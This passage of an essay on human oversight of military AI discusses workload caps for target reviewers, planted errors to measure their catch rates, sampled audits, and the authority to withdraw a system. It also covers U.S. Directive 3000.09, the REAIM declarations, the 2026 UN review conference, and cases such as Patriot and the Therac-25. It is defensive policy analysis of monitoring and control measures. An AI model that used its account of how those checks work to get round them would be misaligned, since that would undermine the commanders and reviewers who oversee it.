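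A cap on workload protects the time available for checking. Twenty reviewers who each work six hours a day and need half an hour per target can review 240 targets a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the commander can increase the number of reviewers to 84, leave the other 760 targets alone, or openly accept that nobody has reviewed them. Without a cap, the same 20 people will probably approve all 1,000, spending about seven minutes on each, and the records will list 1,000 human reviews. The cap slows targeting, and speed is often why the force bought the software. There is good evidence that people monitor machines poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, but little evidence on how many minutes a particular kind of target needs.

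### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Giving people time to check a model's outputs doesn't guarantee that they will. Airports have dealt with the same problem in baggage screening, where real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Armed forces could plant known errors among a model's outputs in the same way.

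If a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, the reviewer will see four planted errors a day and 138 in about five weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. The catch rate can then be used to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors and find 45 real ones, there were probably about 60 real errors, and reviewers missed about 15. Planting errors also helps by giving reviewers something to find. At two and a half minutes per output, they would see a planted error about every two hours, even if the real ones were weeks apart.

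The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors are used. An obviously false label on a clear photograph will make reviewers look better than they are, because a model's real mistakes tend to be on images that people also find hard. The best errors to use are therefore the model's own past mistakes, once someone has established the right answers. Baggage screening is an imperfect precedent because the dangerous objects are known in advance, whereas a false sentence in an intelligence summary can be about anything.

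Planting false targets to test reviewers is also dangerous, because a target that a reviewer approves could reach a weapon or another unit's map. Software would have to remove it immediately after the decision, and that software would need thorough testing too. Commanders might sensibly plant errors only in training and in the early stages of analysis, though this would measure reviewers in calmer conditions than those of a real strike decision.

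### Audits, reports and withdrawal

Some silent failures will escape every earlier check, and a force can find them only by reviewing past outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs, from systemic oversight, which examines many outputs over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Their example of systemic oversight is a designer who monitors a model for drift. No single operator, however alert, could notice a slow decline in accuracy, because it appears only when many outputs are examined together.

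The basic method is to check a random sample of the system's outputs against ground truth. The sample has to include cases in which the system reported nothing, or auditors will find false alarms but overlook misses. Finding a miss may require checking many of these cases. If one unflagged image in 1,000 contains a missile carrier, a random sample of 300 unflagged images has only a 26% chance of including one. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily among images where misses are more likely, such as those that scored just below the alert threshold, and then correcting for the uneven sampling when they estimate the miss rate.

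Incident reports are cheaper, but they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. They are useful mainly because one unit's discovery can warn all the others. Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are more common than accidents and nobody has died, but people will report them only if they don't expect to be punished. The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines "AI incident response" as including the detection and analysis of unintentional drops in performance, but its public text contains no order to set up such a system.

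These measures protect people only if someone has the authority to withdraw a system and knows when to do so. A force can set the threshold in peacetime, for example by deciding to suspend a recogniser once 12 of 150 audited outputs are wrong. Fixing the threshold in advance reduces the temptation to explain away bad results during a campaign. The authority should probably lie outside the programme that bought the system, for the same reasons that favour independent testers.

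A force can realistically withdraw a system only if it can operate without it. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies to whole headquarters. If analysts have not built a target list by hand for three years, their commander may keep using a model he knows is faulty. Keeping the old method usable requires regular exercises and some staff who would otherwise work elsewhere. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which forces depend, which makes withdrawal more clearly a government responsibility. A supplier that discovers a dangerous defect would then have to persuade officials to act.

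### The measures applied to three failures

The table shows which measures could have caught the failures at Dhahran, over Iraq and in the report on the Chinese ship. The judgements are made with hindsight, which makes every measure look better than it would have at the time. The 2003 column covers two separate faults: the broad criteria that led to the loss of the Tornado and the ghost tracks that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

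| Measure | Dhahran, 1991 | Shootdowns, 2003 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Yes: a maximum running time | Perhaps: no firing into friendly air corridors | Perhaps: no boarding on a chatbot's claim alone |
| Staged fielding | Only if an early unit ran for days | Ghost tracks, if early units stood close together | Perhaps, if staff checked every early report |
| Expiry and retesting | Yes, if longer running times triggered a test | Ghost tracks only | Unlikely |
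| Run-time checks | Yes: a counter of hours since restart | Ghost tracks: a warning about nearby radars | Unlikely |
| Independent confirmation | Perhaps: a launch warning from another sensor | Yes: positions of friendly aircraft | Yes: the ship's manifest |
| AI labels | No | No | Probably |
| Workload caps | No | No | Unlikely |
| Planted errors | No | Perhaps, in training | Perhaps |
| Sampled audits | Yes: recorded tracking data | Yes: a review of radar lock-ons | Only if the sample included this report |
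| Incident reporting | Yes, with a stated time limit | Yes, if someone acted on the reports | Only if similar errors had come to light |
| Authority to withdraw | Yes, by ordering regular restarts | F/A-18, by restricting Patriot after the first loss | Unlikely |

Independent confirmation covers the widest range of failures, but it is among the most expensive measures, and at Dhahran the second sensor's data would have had to reach the crew within minutes. A counter that signaled when Alpha Battery should restart its system would have cost almost nothing, but its designers would have had to know that running time mattered. They didn't know this until the Israelis recorded their data.

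Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misidentified aircraft, so expiry dates would not have saved the Tornado. Incident reports might not have saved it either, since pilots were already complaining about lock-ons. The Army lacked an official who had to respond to such evidence by a certain date, either by fixing the fault or by restricting the weapon. Forces that adopt only the measures that gather information are likely to repeat this mistake.

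### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public U.S. rule on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how a weapon uses force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

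Several of the directive's lesser-known provisions address silent failures better than that phrase does. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside the scope of the original approval. The services must monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to set standards for collecting data after fielding, although that office now has half the staff it had in early 2025. The under secretary for research has to oversee the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures.

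The directive's gaps are mostly in what it covers. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not have applied to the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems sensible, since a wrong entry on a target list can kill as many people as a faulty missile. The change would bring targeting software more clearly under the directive's test requirements, but it would still leave out ordinary office chatbots.

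The directive may also change soon, if it hasn't already. The White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for new definitions. An annual review makes sense for a rule about fast-moving technology, but it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the requirements. The memorandum separately ordered intelligence and defence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October. The Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI already provides softer guidance, which encourages "real-time monitoring", as KJZZ reported.

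International texts are weaker. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a legally non-binding "call to action", according to iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Israel attended but did not sign. Later summits in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026) also produced non-binding texts.

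At the first summit, the United States proposed what became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version commits supporters to training that reduces automation bias, and to safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which works only after somebody has noticed the behaviour. The February proposal had also used the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define. The final version dropped the phrase and asks only that personnel "exercise appropriate care". Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, asked about the summit's statement, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?"

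### The UN talks and the 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, a December 2024 resolution on these weapons passed by 166 votes to 3.

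The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Before it opened, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, tried and failed to start negotiations on rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

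The experts can now recommend a legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. Both descriptions are fair, but the conference will not lead to a new international limit on any weapon before 2028.

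The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Negotiators would have to decide whether "unpredictable" refers to individual failures or to failure rates. A ban on weapons when nobody can predict which images they will get wrong would cover every weapon that relies on a learned recogniser. The treaty could instead ban weapons when nobody has measured their failure rate in the conditions of use. A manufacturer could then comply by testing the weapon, and a commander would break the rule by taking it somewhere it had not been tested. This second definition is more practical, and it would make limits on where and for how long a weapon may be used legally binding.

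Even a strong treaty might miss much of the problem, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a treaty would probably not cover a system in which a model proposes targets and a tired officer approves them, however few of the model's errors the officer catches.

### Whether the limits cost too much

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. NDTV reported that the American targeting doctrine revised in April goes further in stating that the speed of future warfare, and enemies' advances in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems". On this view, an army that limits its drones to three attacks, or waits for a second source,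 will lose to an army without those limits.

Limits reduce the number of targets a force can attack, but not always its military effectiveness. In the example of the city, suppose the force can send 128 drones to look more closely at possible missile carriers. It will find about 11 carriers if it follows the recogniser's unconfirmed alerts, and about 78 if it follows only the confirmed ones. Waiting for confirmation takes time, and the force loses some carriers as a result, but it still finds about seven times as many with the same drones. The same reasoning applies to missiles, analysts and anything else in short supply.

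The objection is much stronger when missing a target has very serious consequences. Against a swarm of incoming drones, a system that must stop for authorization after three shots may get its crew killed. Commanders therefore need different limits for different tasks, and should be able to change them as long as each change is recorded and someone is responsible for it. An army that removed the limits from every system because they are unworkable in air defence would lose their protection in tasks where they do little harm.

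Human review is also hardest in air defence. A Scud travelling at 1,676 metres per second covers 100 kilometres in a minute, which leaves little time to consult anyone. The directive therefore exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases, vehicles or ships against urgent or overwhelming attacks and target only equipment, though they must still be tested.

Before an attack, officers can decide which sectors the system may fire into and keep friendly flight paths out of them. Software can then check those boundaries in milliseconds while the system operates. People can also review slower targets. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is long enough to telephone somebody who knows where friendly aircraft are.

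A rule that waives review for fast, urgent threats has to use the measured speed, not the system's label. The Tornado's crew died because Patriot had put their aircraft in that category, so a rule based on the label would have waived review for them too. Ghost tracks are harder to handle because their measured speed is also false. The best protection against them is a second radar far enough away to be unaffected by the interference.

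### When a human check is worse than none

The last objection comes from people who want more safety. Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argued in an opinion piece for Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. He thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because "it creates confidence without control". Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

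Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that was supposed to be safe because an operator had to confirm its actions. It stopped so often, with such poorly explained error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. The software had serious faults, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave another overdose each time. Confirmation was useless because the screen did not show what dose the patient had received.

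That shows how a human check can fail, but not that it is worse than having none. If a model errs in 1% of cases and a bored reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, errors get through in 0.8% of cases, which is a small improvement. The check does harm when other people rely on it. Suppose a buyer expects the reviewer to catch 90% of errors, and so accepts a cheaper model that errs in 3% of cases. The buyer expects errors to get through in 0.3% of cases, but they get through in 2.4%, more than twice the rate for the better model with no reviewer.

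Dickerson is therefore right wherever a force has relaxed its testing, its limits or its independent checks on the assumption that somebody will catch the mistakes. Until a programme has used planted errors to measure what its reviewers catch, it should assume in any safety claim that they catch nothing, and set its limits accordingly. It can keep the reviewers, who may still stop an obvious disaster, but the rest of the design has to be acceptable without them.
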